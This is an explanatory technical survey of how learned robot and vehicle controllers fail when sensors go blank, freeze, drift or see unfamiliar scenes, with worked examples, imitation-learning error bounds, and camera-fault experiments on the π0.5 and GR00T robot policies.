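# How learned controllers fail when their sensing is degraded or unfamiliar, and whether the failure is noticed

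## The control loop and the ways sensing goes wrong

A learned controller, also called a policy, is a trained model that turns sensor readings into actions for a robot, vehicle or aircraft. It runs in a loop in which a reading comes in, a command goes out to the motors or steering, the machine moves, and a new reading arrives. Learned controllers now keep legged robots upright, drive cars and move robot arms. They all depend on sensors, and sensors can go wrong in many ways, some of which leave no obvious mark on the data. How a controller responds to a bad reading is a separate problem from whether any part of the system detects that the reading is bad.

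### The loop

The state is how the system really is: where a robot stands, how fast it is turning, where the cup is on the table. The reading is whatever the sensors output about that state, and the controller has no other access to it. With $x_t$ for the state at step $t$, $o_t$ for the reading and $a_t$ for the action, one turn of the loop is

$$o_t \sim p(o \mid x_t), \qquad a_t = \pi(o_t), \qquad x_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid x_t, a_t).$$

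The sensors ($p$) turn the state into a reading, the controller ($\pi$) maps the reading to an action, and physics ($P$) turns the old state and the action into the next state. The formula leaves out the memory of earlier readings that many controllers also keep. A bad reading changes the action and therefore the next state, which produces the next reading, so its effects can last beyond that step.

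In a conventional robot, separate pieces of software do this work. The Stanford textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle of seeing, thinking and acting, in which software extracts objects and distances from raw signals, combines them over time into an estimate of the state, makes a plan, and follows the plan with feedback. The pieces run at different speeds. In the book's example of a four-rotor drone, the planner revises the path about 10 times a second, while the flight controller issues corrections about 200 times a second. A bad motion reading can therefore affect about twenty commands before the planner's next update.

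In a learned controller, a trained model handles part or all of the control loop, instead of rules written by hand. In reinforcement learning, the controller tries actions, usually in simulation, and training adjusts it to collect more of a numerical reward. In imitation learning, training fits the controller to recorded demonstrations, so that it does roughly what a demonstrator did in the same situation. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large model that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. Developers typically start with a network that already handles images and text, then train it on demonstrations. Examples include π0.5, GR00T and OpenVLA, an openly released model with seven billion parameters.

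A conventional system computes an explicit estimate of the state, which an engineer can log and check. A learned model that goes straight from pixels to motor commands may have no such estimate. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, point out that an operator may then have little outside evidence that the policy has left the range where it is competent. Many machines are hybrids, though. On many walking robots, a conventional estimator works out the position and a learned policy acts on the estimate.

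### Kinds of sensing fault

Every sensor has some error, which Gammelli and colleagues define as the measured value minus the true one. Calibration can in principle remove the systematic part of this error, and the rest is random. A sensing fault goes beyond this ordinary error. Balaban, Saxena and colleagues define it in *Modeling, Detection, and Disambiguation of Sensor Faults for Aerospace Applications* as an unexpected deviation in the output when nothing is wrong with the system being measured. By this definition, a high temperature reading from a motor that is overheating is not a fault.

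Balaban and colleagues sort sensor faults into bias, drift, scaling (the right shape at the wrong size), noise, and hard faults, where the signal vanishes or sticks. Work on cameras and networked systems adds image corruption and delay. The table lists seven faults, where $v_t$ is the value a healthy sensor would output.

| Fault | What the controller receives at step $t$ |
|---|---|
| Blank | Zero: a black image or a dead signal |
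| Freeze | $v_{t_0}$, the value from the moment the fault began, repeated |
| Constant bias | $v_t + b$ |
| Slow drift | $v_t + b(t)$, where $b(t)$ changes gradually |
| Noise | $v_t + \varepsilon_t$, with a fresh random error at each step |
| Delay | $v_{t-\tau}$, a correct value that is $\tau$ seconds old |
| Image corruption | The right scene, partly hidden, blurred or washed out |

A camera goes blank when a worker's hand or a nearby object covers it (Suh, Han and colleagues, *Blackout vs. Freeze*, 2026). The image freezes when a sensor or communication failure stops the updates and the controller keeps receiving the last frame.

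Bias often comes from wrong calibration or a physical change in the sensor. Avram, Zhang and Campbell report that in small drones, temperature changes and vibration cause both bias and excessive noise in cheap gyroscopes and accelerometers, which measure rotation and acceleration. A single bias can stop a robot. *When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail* (2026) reports an experiment on a Go2, a four-legged robot, commanded to walk at half a metre a second. An error of 0.3 radians (about 17 degrees) per second on the gyroscope for left-right turning prevented walking in all 16 episodes.

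Slow drift can come from the sensor itself or from the calculations done on its readings. Long exposure to heat changes the metal in a thermocouple, so its temperature reading drifts. In an inertial measurement unit, which combines gyroscopes and accelerometers, the calculations accumulate error. Software adds up the gyroscope's readings to estimate which way is down, subtracts gravity in that direction from the accelerometer's readings, and adds up what remains, once for velocity and again for position. If the estimate of "down" is off by a constant one degree, about 0.17 m/s² of gravity is counted as real acceleration, and after ten seconds the position is wrong by more than eight metres. Gammelli and colleagues give the usual remedy, which is periodic correction from an outside reference such as satellite positioning.

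When a train's wheels slip, the speed measured by the wheel sensors gradually drifts from the true speed. *Robust Odometry using Sensor Consensus Analysis* (2018) explains that this is hard to catch because the slipping wheels accelerate no faster than the train itself could, so the sensor data contain no isolated spike to reject.

Delay arises from slow communication, dropped frames or vision software that runs out of step with the rest of the system. *Alpha* (2026), a framework for injecting faults into robot arms under the direction of a language model, includes delay at three intensities, with requested lags from 0.56 to 1.5 seconds. The simulator had stored only half a second of history when the planner requested the scene, so all three settings produced the same 0.5-second lag. Severity labels in this literature are worth checking against what the robot received.

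Image corruption covers glare, headlight bloom, motion blur, water droplets, mud and snow. *From Modality Performance to Graceful Degradation* (Viktor, 2026), a review of 65 studies of vehicle sensing, lists all of these. In *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, Ceccarelli and Secci (2020) catalogued the failure modes of a vehicle camera and wrote software to reproduce them. They then fed the corrupted images to six object detectors and to a driving agent in a simulator.

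Researchers usually reproduce sensor faults in software because real ones are hard to provoke on demand, and Balaban and colleagues found few recordings of them. Simulated faults are simpler than real ones, however. In *Reliable Virtual Sensing*, Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of ten fault types and corrupted one sensor channel at a time. Viktor points out that degradation on the road rarely has one cause; low sun tends to come with a wet road and spray from the vehicle in front. Even with the simpler faults, each of the six kinds of model that Brandt and colleagues tested did worse than a constant guess at the training average under at least one corruption. These models estimate hard-to-measure quantities such as tyre temperature and do not control anything, so the result bears on controllers only indirectly.

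### Unfamiliar scenes and healthy sensors

A healthy sensor can also produce a reading unlike anything in training. For example, a vision system trained only on daytime images will receive such readings at night. An out-of-distribution input is any reading unlike those the controller trained on, whether or not the sensor is at fault.

*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) splits one step of the loop into the starting state, the mechanism that produces the reading, the policy as implemented, the physics and the reward, and classifies shifts by which of these changed. A sensing fault changes $p(o \mid x)$, so the same state now yields a different reading. An unfamiliar scene leaves $p(o \mid x)$ unchanged but changes which states occur. The label "out-of-distribution" covers both cases without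 distinguishing them. None of the studies selected for comparison in the paper had changed the reading mechanism, so a published claim of robustness to "distribution shift" may not apply to a broken sensor.

The controller cannot always tell from its inputs whether a problem lies in its sensing or in the environment. Viktor observes that low confidence in a camera image may come from an ambiguous scene, heavy rain, a dirty lens or a failed processing step, and that the right response depends on the cause. Wiping the lens, for example, does not help in fog. The distinction is also imprecise. Suh and colleagues group a lighting outage with a covered lens because the policy receives a dark image either way, although a camera in a dark room is working properly.

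*A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) noted that the field had no agreed definition of out-of-distribution data and separated two ideas behind the phrase. One is whether the test data came from a different distribution than the training data. The other is whether a particular model's prediction on a particular input can be trusted. Even with no shift in distribution, a model may do badly on rare inputs that a finite training set barely covered. Some errors are also harmless. In the paper's example of a delivery drone, failing to detect an unfamiliar species of bird far away is less likely to cause a collision than failing to detect a nearby tree.

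*EqC* (2026), a later paper on detecting failures in robot manipulation, adopts this as a design rule and labels a run only by whether the robot completed the task. It argues that novelty detectors trigger needless human takeovers by flagging unfamiliar runs that the robot is handling well, while runs in a standard set-up often fail through slipping contact, occlusion or small control errors that compound. Mahato and Ren's experiments with OpenVLA are broadly consistent with this. The model failed in 43 of 100 simulated episodes with unaltered images, and in none of 100 when they shifted the colours. There is no obvious reason for recolouring to help, so the zero should be treated with some caution, but the 43 failures on ordinary images show that a familiar view is little guarantee of success.

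Sensing faults are an even clearer example of input that is familiar but dangerous. A frozen camera frame is an ordinary picture, possibly much like thousands in the training data, and is wrong only because it is old. A faulty gyroscope might read 0.3 radians per second, which is also what a healthy one would read on a turning robot.

### Announced and silent faults

A sensor fault is announced if a signal, such as an error code or a lost connection, shows that the sensor has failed, and silent if the data still look plausible and there is no such signal. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026) contrasts silent failures, in which the machine keeps operating while its internal picture of the world becomes unsafe, with the visible failures of ordinary software, such as a program crashing or a controller returning an error.

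Sensor bias and drift can easily go unnoticed. Balaban and colleagues mention the term "tame" for faults that stay near the signal's normal range and correlate with the signal. Simple range checks do not catch these faults. Adding sensors does not guarantee that a fault will be noticed because, according to Viktor, a model that fuses several inputs may keep giving plausible outputs after one input has become unreliable. A US investigation of Tesla concerns driving in which glare or fog degrades the cameras and the driver may get no warning.

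Whether a fault is silent depends on the system around the sensor as well as on the physical damage. Adding a brightness check turns a black frame without an error code into an announced fault. Comparing successive frames might expose a frozen camera feed, which no single-frame check can do. Experimenters can also make faults silent on purpose. In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025), up to five of a simulated driving agent's sensors fail without the agent being told, so it has to work out from the data which sensors still carry useful information.

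### Two meanings of drift

Engineers use "drift" to mean either sensor drift, which is a slow change in the error of a reading, or state drift, which is a slow departure of the real system from where it should be. A parked robot with a warming gyroscope can have sensor drift without state drift.

State drift can happen even when every sensor is working. *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults* (2026) describes a test in which experimenters locked one joint of a simulated arm for a set number of steps, then released it and let the policy try to finish the task. The longer the joint had been locked, the less often the policy succeeded. By the time the joint was released, the arm was in a position far from those the policy was trained on, and restoring the joint did not return the arm to a familiar position.

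Sensor drift can also make a robot's actual state drift. *From Festival Video to the Stage* (2026) reports this in a dancing humanoid robot whose estimate of its own position drifted. The policy acted on the estimate and corrected for an error that did not exist, so the robot drifted sideways. In dances with long stretches on one leg, it fell.

### Coping and noticing

A controller copes with a fault if it still does its job acceptably, and notices the fault if some component produces a usable sign that something is wrong. It can do either without the other.

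A controller can cope with degraded sensing without detecting the problem. *ERA* (2026) describes 1,000 episodes in which a system searched simulated homes for objects while its position estimate accumulated random, uncorrected error. At the highest noise level, the estimate was off by an average of 0.96 metres and 11.4 degrees by the end, but the system kept 95% of the success rate it had with exact positions. Suh and colleagues saw something similar on a real arm. With the scene camera black from the start and no fault detector attached, π0.5 still put a block in a bowl in 9 of 10 trials, with its wrist camera and joint sensors working. This ability to cope is useful, but it uses up a margin that nobody is measuring. If the wrist camera fails next, there will have been no warning that the scene camera had already failed.

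Mahato and Ren found the opposite pattern. A black rectangle over part of the image cut OpenVLA's success rate from 57% to 17%. They recorded the network's internal activity and fitted a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the steps shortly before a failure. Within failed episodes, the probe had an AUROC of 0.972, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. The activity therefore contained a sign of approaching failure, but the policy still failed. Sinha and colleagues note that a robot must always choose some action. A warning helps only if the robot has a better action to switch to.

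The 0.972 is also limited evidence, because Mahato and Ren fitted and tested the probe on the same tasks and starting positions with a single random seed. They call the result retrospective separability, which is a weaker claim than prediction on new episodes. At the threshold they chose, the probe raised 3.32 warnings per episode even on clean images.

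## How a wrong reading becomes a wrong action

A trained network applies a fixed series of calculations to a reading, and the resulting numbers are the action. It produces an action from any input of the right size, including a black image or random static. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes the data for imitation learning as pairs of a reading and an expert's action. No pair is labelled "I cannot tell", so the network has no such output unless an engineer adds one.

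Even when the sensors work properly, a reading may not contain enough information to determine the right action. Xu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *How Are Learned Perception-Based Controllers Impacted by the Limits of Robust Control?*, mention a pedestrian hidden behind a parked vehicle, whom no perception system can detect from the image. The network still outputs an action. If it was trained to minimise squared error, that action will be close to the average of what demonstrators did in situations that looked the same. If half the drivers passed an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average action would steer the car into it. Some policies output a spread of possible actions, and a wide spread might indicate uncertainty. But something outside the policy has to check the spread, and ordinary training does not guarantee that the spread will widen on unfamiliar inputs.

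### One system, three faults

The damage from a wrong action depends on what the loop does with it afterwards. Let $x_t$ be how far a balancing machine leans from upright, in arbitrary units, with

$$x_{t+1} = 1.1\,x_t + a_t, \qquad a_t = -0.6\,o_t.$$

Without control, the lean grows by 10% a step. With a working sensor, $o_t = x_t$, the correction outweighs the growth and the lean halves at every step. The controller here is a single multiplication, to keep the arithmetic simple; a trained network would respond to each fault differently. The table shows the lean over time, starting from 0.1.

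| Reading | Step 2 | Step 5 | Step 10 | Step 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.025 | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Constant bias of 0.1 | −0.065 | −0.113 | −0.120 | −0.120 |
| Blank (zero) | 0.121 | 0.161 | 0.259 | 1.083 |
| Frozen at 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.205 | −0.697 | −4.817 |

With a constant bias $b$, the loop becomes $x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t - 0.6b$, which settles at $x = -1.2b$. The machine ends up leaning in the opposite direction to the bias, by slightly more than the bias. The error stops growing because the reading still rises and falls with the true lean, so the feedback still stabilizes the machine, but around the wrong point.

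A blank reading of zero produces an action of zero. Nothing opposes the natural growth, and the lean reaches about 1.1 after 25 steps.

A reading frozen at 0.1 produces an action of −0.06 at every step. By step 2 the machine is closer to upright than it would be with a healthy sensor, because the correction has not shrunk with the lean. But the same push continues after the machine passes upright, and it now adds to the fall. The lean follows $x_t = 0.6 - 0.5 \times 1.1^t$, and by step 25 it is about −4.8, more than four times as far from upright as with the blank.

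A plausible frozen value can therefore do more harm than no value, because the controller keeps applying a correction that is no longer right. If the strength of the correction is $k$ instead of 0.6, a frozen reading ends up worse than a blank one whenever $k$ exceeds 0.2, and the harm grows with $k$. This means that tuning a controller to respond strongly to good readings also increases the harm when its reading freezes.

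This ranking does not hold in general. In this example zero means "upright", so a blank leads to inaction. If the task were to hold a lean of 1, a reading of zero would produce a large false error, and the controller would keep pushing to correct it indefinitely. The outcome also depends on the physics. If the factor were 0.9 instead of 1.1, the machine would right itself when left alone, so the blank would be harmless and the freeze would leave a fixed lean of −0.6. For a trained network, the action that a black image will produce can't be predicted from first principles, so Suh and colleagues tested both faults on robot policies.

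### Errors that compound

The controller in the example follows the same rule however far the machine leans. An imitation-trained controller has a further weakness, because demonstrations cover only the states the expert visited. A small error moves the machine slightly off the expert's path, to a state with fewer examples nearby, where the next error is likely to be larger. Researchers call this compounding error, and it happens even when the sensors work correctly. Ross and Bagnell showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010) that the resulting loss in performance can grow with the square of the task's length.

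The argument is short. Suppose the policy picks a different action from the expert's with probability $\varepsilon$ per step, measured on states the expert visits, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Over $T$ steps, the chance of at least one slip is at most $T\varepsilon$. After a slip the policy may be somewhere it has never seen, and in the worst case it pays the full cost for the rest of the run, at most $T$. Writing $J$ for the total cost of a run, $\pi$ for the learned policy and $\pi^*$ for the expert, this gives

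$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon.$$

If a controller slips once in a thousand steps, the extra loss on a 100-step task can be as high as 10 out of a possible 100. Doubling the length of the task raises that maximum to 40.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, add that the bound is tight, meaning that some problems do behave this way. They cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a model learns to predict each item of a sequence from the correct previous item, but then has to predict from its own outputs. For the same numbers, Kääriäinen's formula gives about 4.7 expected mistakes per run, compared with 0.1 if no mistake led to others.

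The extra cost is lower when mistakes are recoverable. If the expert could take over after a bad action and lose at most $u$ in total because of it, Ross and colleagues show that the extra cost falls to $uT\varepsilon$, which grows only in proportion to $T$ as long as $u$ stays small. But $\varepsilon$ must now hold on the states the learner itself visits. Their algorithm, DAgger (dataset aggregation), achieves this by letting the learner act, asking the expert what the learner should have done in each state it reached, adding the answers to the data and retraining. They tested it on a kart-racing game and on Super Mario Bros., where asking the expert is easy. It is harder to ask a human driver for the right steering angle after the car has left the road.

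These bounds also assume that sensors produce readings the same way in training and in use. A sensing fault breaks that assumption, so an $\varepsilon$ measured on clean recordings does not bound the errors a faulty sensor causes. Even a brief fault can leave the machine in a state that no demonstration covered, much as the temporarily locked joint did.

#### When the growth disappears

For more than a decade, the standard warning about plain imitation (behaviour cloning) was that its error could grow with the square of the run length $T$. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) found in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that this was partly a product of the analysis. They train with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy more the less probability it gave to the expert's action, and count errors by whole runs instead of by steps.

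For an expert that always does the same thing in the same state, the reasoning goes roughly as follows. Take a finite set $\Pi$ of candidate policies and $n$ recorded runs. A candidate that departs from the expert somewhere in more than about $\log|\Pi|/n$ of all runs would almost certainly have contradicted at least one of the recordings, and training would have rejected it. The length of the run does not appear in that figure, since a longer recording also contains more steps on which to catch a bad candidate. If the most a run can lose is $R$, the expected loss is on the order of

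$$\frac{R\,\log|\Pi|}{n}.$$

When the total at stake is fixed, task length drops out. If the controller can lose up to 1 at each step, then $R = T$ and the growth is linear in task length.

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated two-legged walker and an Atari game. In both, the imitator's shortfall stayed level or shrank slightly as the task got longer.

This result depends on three conditions, however. The same network must be used at every time step, because quadratic growth returns if each step has its own policy. The expert must be consistent, because quadratic growth can be unavoidable when the expert acts partly at random and every step counts. Human demonstrators are rarely that consistent. Finally, the set $\Pi$ must contain the expert's own policy. In *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) study what happens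 when it does not, for instance because a robot perceives the scene differently from the human it copies. The learner must then make some mistakes, and they argue that it has to interact with the environment to handle them. A robot with a degraded camera, copying someone who could see clearly, seems to fit that description well.

#### When it becomes exponential

A deeper difficulty for robots is that the 2010 and 2024 results both require the learner to match the expert's action exactly most of the time. That is reasonable for chess moves, but steering angles are continuous. If the expert steers 3.00 degrees and the policy steers 3.01, the actions differ, and the same is true at practically every other step. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) illustrates this with a simple curve-fitting problem. From $n$ exact samples,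 a learner can get within about $1/n$ of the whole curve but match it exactly at essentially no points. The $\varepsilon$ of the older theory is then close to 1, so the bound is useless.

They prove instead that the error can grow exponentially, which is worse than quadratic. They construct control problems in which the physics is smooth and disturbances die out on their own, whether the expert is controlling the system or nobody is. In these problems, any "simple" imitator, whose action varies smoothly with the state apart from random noise of a fixed kind, can suffer an error at least proportional to $1.05^T$ times the best achievable training error, up to a cap. At that rate the error doubles about every 14 steps. This holds for any training algorithm that learns only from the expert's recordings.

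The proof relies on ambiguity about the physics. In a one-dimensional version, the machine follows either $x_{t+1} = 1.1x_t + a_t$ or $x_{t+1} = -1.1x_t + a_t$, and the learner cannot tell which from the demonstrations. The controller $a_t = -0.6x_t$ halves the error in the first case and multiplies it by 1.7 in the second. Any other fixed multiple of $x_t$ also fails in at least one case. An engineer who knew the physics could rule out the unstable combinations.

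In experiments on the full construction, random actions kept the error lower than any trained policy did, because the system was stable when left alone and trying to copy the expert destabilised it. During training, the error in operation rose while the error on held-out recordings fell, so a developer who checked only the recordings would have seen steady improvement.

Simchowitz and colleagues show that if the physics is unstable without control, the factor can reach $2^T$ for every possible imitator. The proof needs a state with many dimensions, about 43 for a task of 100 steps, so it does not cover the leaning machine above, where the growth came from losing the reading.

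These are worst cases, and they do not show that typical robots behave this way. The simulated walker in the experiments of Foster and colleagues also had continuous actions, and its losses did not grow with task length. One remedy that Simchowitz and colleagues identify is action chunking, now common in robot learning, in which the policy outputs several actions at once and the robot carries them out before using a new reading. In their tests on the stable system, policies that committed to chunks of actions avoided the exponential growth. Another remedy is training data that covers the area around the expert's path as well as the path itself. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) examines both. When sensing is unreliable, however, chunking can let a single corrupted frame determine a whole chunk of movement before the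 robot uses a later frame to correct it.

### Learning the wrong cue

A policy can also act wrongly on a correct reading by relying on the wrong part of it. De Haan and colleagues illustrate this with two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One sees images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light matches braking almost perfectly in the recordings, so the network can fit them by braking when the light is on. When this network drives, the light stays off until it brakes, so it does not stop for a pedestrian. The other network is trained with the dashboard masked, so it has to respond to the pedestrian, and it drives well. De Haan and colleagues call the first network's error causal misidentification, or causal confusion, because the policy treats an effect of the expert's action as its cause.

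They then produced the effect on purpose. In a hill-climbing car problem, a simulated one-legged hopper and three Atari games, they added the expert's previous action to the reading, either as an extra number or as a small symbol on the screen. Policies with this extra information either needed far more demonstrations to match policies without it or never caught up. All the policies had almost no error on held-out recordings. In Pong, the policy with the extra symbol scored lower in play even though it had less error on the recordings.

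The same pattern appears in driving. De Haan and colleagues cite results by Wang and colleagues from the video game GTA V, where one policy received the car's past positions and an otherwise identical one did not. The policy with the history predicted held-out demonstrations better, with a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989 (lower is better), but it drove worse. It covered about half the distance, 145 units against 269, and averaged 6.5 collisions against 3.4. The difference in distance is the firmer result because the collision counts varied a great deal between runs.

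People act smoothly, so what a driver did a tenth of a second ago is an excellent predictor of what the driver is doing now. A controller trained to imitate drivers can learn to repeat the previous action more easily than it can learn to recognise a pedestrian. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem and treats it as a common form of causal confusion in policies that receive a history of readings. History can also help, because a controller with memory can fall back on earlier readings when a sensor drops out.

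A pure copycat controller, which just repeats its last action, has the same effect on the leaning machine as a frozen sensor. If its first output is −0.06, the machine follows the same path to −4.8, even though every reading is correct. A partial copycat would respond only weakly to its camera, so a camera failure would make little difference for a while. This might well look like robustness in a test on a long straight road.

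Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) also stress in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* that low error on recordings gives no protection. The usual way to tell a cause from a mere correlate is to intervene. De Haan and colleagues train one network that can run with any subset of the input factors switched off, then find the right subset by trying the variants in the environment or by asking the expert about states where the variants disagree. Pfrommer and colleagues instead vary each demonstration's starting state and use the results to mask misleading inputs. They tested this on two small simulated systems, a balancing pole and a reaching arm.

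### Limits set by the measurement

In principle, a better policy could have done better in all the cases so far, but some measurements are too poor for any controller to do well with. For example, balancing a broomstick on your palm is easier when you look at the top of the stick than when you look at your hand. Xu and colleagues used this difference to test whether learned controllers run into the limits that control theory sets.

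Their simulated cart carries a one-metre pole and can move along a track, with a camera facing it head-on. They varied how much of the upper pole was hidden, so that the highest visible point was at 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 or 0.7 metres, and the controller worked from the distance to that point. It received either the exact distance or a network's estimate from depth images or ordinary colour images. The estimates were good, with a typical error of 0.03% of the range for depth images and 0.25% for colour.

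A lower viewpoint hurts because of how the pole moves. When the cart pushes right, a point below the tip first moves right with it, and then left as the pole tips over. The reading's first response to a correction is thus in the wrong direction. Control theory turns this into a number. Let $p > 1$ be the factor by which an uncontrolled tilt grows per time step, and let $q > 1$ be a second factor that describes the wrong-way response and moves closer to $p$ as the visible point gets lower. For small tilts, the worst-case amplification of sensor noise, $\|T\|_\infty$, then satisfies

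$$\|T\|_\infty \ge \left|\frac{pq - 1}{p - q}\right|$$

for every possible controller, learned or designed. As $q$ approaches $p$, the denominator shrinks and the unavoidable amplification grows. With the masses, pole length and time step of the simulator, the formula gives about 2.1 at a visible height of 0.9 metres, 2.9 at 0.8 and 3.9 at 0.7. With the whole pole in view the minimum is 1.

Xu and colleagues compared two controllers. One was trained by reinforcement learning for up to 10,000 episodes and used the last 200 distance estimates. The other was an H-infinity controller, a type designed to minimise worst-case amplification, built on a linear model fitted to recorded motion. A trial succeeded if the pole stayed up for ten seconds. The table gives success rates over 100 trials for each combination.

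| Highest visible point | Learned: exact | Learned: depth | Learned: colour | H-infinity: exact | H-infinity: depth | H-infinity: colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 100% | 100% | 58% | 76% | 66% | 35% |
| 0.9 m | 100% | 99% | 1% | 57% | 41% | 31% |
| 0.8 m | 100% | 69% | 0% | 26% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.7 m | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The results broadly match the theory. Success falls as the visible point gets lower, and a little noise harms the learned controller far more at 0.9 metres than with the whole pole in view. Xu and colleagues conclude that the limits of classical control also apply to learned controllers, affecting both their final performance and how long they take to train.

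Amplified sensor noise cannot explain the bottom row, because at 0.7 metres the learned controller failed every trial even with exact distances. Balancing from that view was possible. In a separate test, a controller designed with a model of the full state used colour images at 0.7 metres and recovered from a starting tilt of 6.3 degrees, whereas the main trials began within about 3 degrees of upright. Xu and colleagues suspect that in the harder settings only nearly optimal policies earn enough reward to learn from. So the learned controllers got worse in the direction the theory predicts, but at least some failed well before reaching the theoretical limit.

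Every controller trained with the same camera and the same hidden section of pole as in testing, so unfamiliar input cannot explain these failures, and a detector for unusual readings would not have flagged them. At 0.9 metres, the same learning algorithm succeeded in 1% of trials with colour images and 99% with depth images, so a better sensor fixed the problem there.

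## What robot and driving models do when their cameras fail

In the balancing example, a frozen reading did more harm than a blank one. Suh and colleagues tried both faults on two large robot models and found freezing was usually worse there too. They recorded how the arm moved as well as whether it finished the task. Most research on camera problems records only task success, so it does not show whether the model gave any sign that something was wrong.

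### Black and frozen cameras on a robot arm

The two models were Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T. Each controlled a simulated arm in LIBERO, a standard set of table-top tasks such as opening a drawer and putting a bowl inside. The models received images from a scene camera, which showed the whole table, and a wrist camera, which showed whatever the gripper was approaching. They also received proprioception, which here means the gripper's position, its orientation and how far its fingers were open.

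Suh and colleagues blacked out or froze one camera at a time. They also trained a second version of each policy without proprioception. The table gives success rates for faults that lasted the whole episode, with 450 episodes per cell.

| Policy | Working cameras | Scene black | Scene frozen | Wrist black | Wrist frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 93.1% | 28.9% | 5.8% | 13.1% | 3.6% |
| π0.5 without proprioception | 94.4% | 9.1% | 0.2% | 1.8% | 0.0% |
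| GR00T | 98.7% | 51.6% | 9.3% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| GR00T without proprioception | 97.1% | 34.4% | 5.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A frozen camera never did better than a black one, and wrist faults cost more than scene faults in every row.

The arm also failed in different ways. The next table shows percentages of episodes for wrist-camera faults in one group of LIBERO tasks. Each column covers 150 episodes with the policies that use proprioception.

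| Outcome | π0.5, black | π0.5, frozen | GR00T, black | GR00T, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 21.3% | 0.0% | 8.0% | 0.0% |
| Contact force above 100 newtons for at least five steps (0.25 s) | 0.0% | 36.0% | 3.3% | 28.0% |
| A joint above its speed limit | 0.0% | 38.0% | 3.3% | 82.0% |

With the frozen image, π0.5 spent 19.5% of its time steps touching objects it was not supposed to touch, compared with 1.4% with the black image. It pushed another object more than 2 cm out of place in 42.7% of episodes with the frozen image and 5.3% with the black image.

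Suh and colleagues present these as different outcomes at similarly low success rates. But π0.5's success rates of 21.3% and 0% are not very similar, and failed episodes run longer, which leaves more time for accidents. Still, most of the blackout episodes also failed, so longer runs can't account for much of such a large gap in accidents.

A frozen camera image does its harm after a delay. Suh and colleagues compared the direction of the arm's commands with those from a run with working cameras, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. π0.5 scored 1.00 in the first second after the wrist camera's image froze, but −0.10 between 2.5 and 4 seconds. When the image was black instead, the score fell only from 0.99 to 0.74. The balancing machine followed much the same pattern.

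π0.5's commands were no larger on average with a frozen wrist image than with a black one, so large commands do not explain the joint speeds. Persistence might. A policy that keeps pushing the same way drives the arm toward the edge of its reach, where a small movement of the hand can require a fast turn of the joints. GR00T's arm came close to a joint limit in 81.3% of the frozen episodes and 20.7% of the black ones, which fits this guess.

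When the wrist-camera fault began after the gripper had closed, few of the extra speed violations with a frozen image occurred within the first 2.5 seconds. A check that detected the frozen image in that time could stop the arm before most of them.

Robots may drop objects more often when a camera goes black than when its image freezes. When the wrist camera failed after the gripper had closed, π0.5 dropped its object in 6 of 150 episodes with a black image and 3 with a frozen one. GR00T dropped it in 10 and 6. These counts are too small to be conclusive, and freezing the scene camera led to more drops than blacking it out. Without proprioception, the difference is much clearer. π0.5 had 43 drops under blackout and 10 under freezing, and GR00T had 64 and 10. Under blackout, the policies switched more often between closing and opening the gripper, which probably explains some of the drops.

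The effect also depends on when the camera fails. π0.5 succeeded in 77.3% of episodes when the wrist camera went black after the gripper had closed, compared with 21.3% when it was black from the start. When the wrist camera froze after the gripper had closed, the success rate was 69.3%. The wrist view is probably needed mainly for grasping the object. The scene camera is still needed afterward to find the destination, and when it froze after the grasp, π0.5 succeeded in only 6.7% of episodes.

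### What the arm's sense of its own position adds

Proprioception helps mostly when the image is black. In the same 150-episode tests, it raised π0.5's success with a black wrist camera from 0% to 21.3%. With a frozen wrist camera, success stayed near zero with or without proprioception.

Position readings (proprioception) give the location of the gripper but not of the bowl. Suh and colleagues tested how much this matters by making parts of the scene invisible to one camera at a time. When they hid the arm's links and the gripper's palm from the scene camera, π0.5 succeeded in 18.7% of episodes without proprioception and 63.3% with it. When they hid the objects from the wrist camera, it succeeded in 2.7% of episodes with or without proprioception, even though the scene camera still showed every object.

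The scene view alone contains enough information for most of these tasks. In *LIBERO-Occ*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave π0.5 only the main camera view, and it completed 90% of ordinary LIBERO tasks. The collapse that Suh and colleagues saw therefore seems to come from what their policy had learned to rely on. In a further test, Suh and colleagues moved the target by 3 cm in one camera's image and left the other image alone. Close to the target, the policy almost ignored the scene camera, which could have replaced a failed wrist camera. With the gripper within 6 cm of the target, π0.5's commanded motion shifted by 87% of the full correction when the wrist image changed, and by 3% when the scene image changed. Beyond 24 cm, the figures were 61% and 38%.

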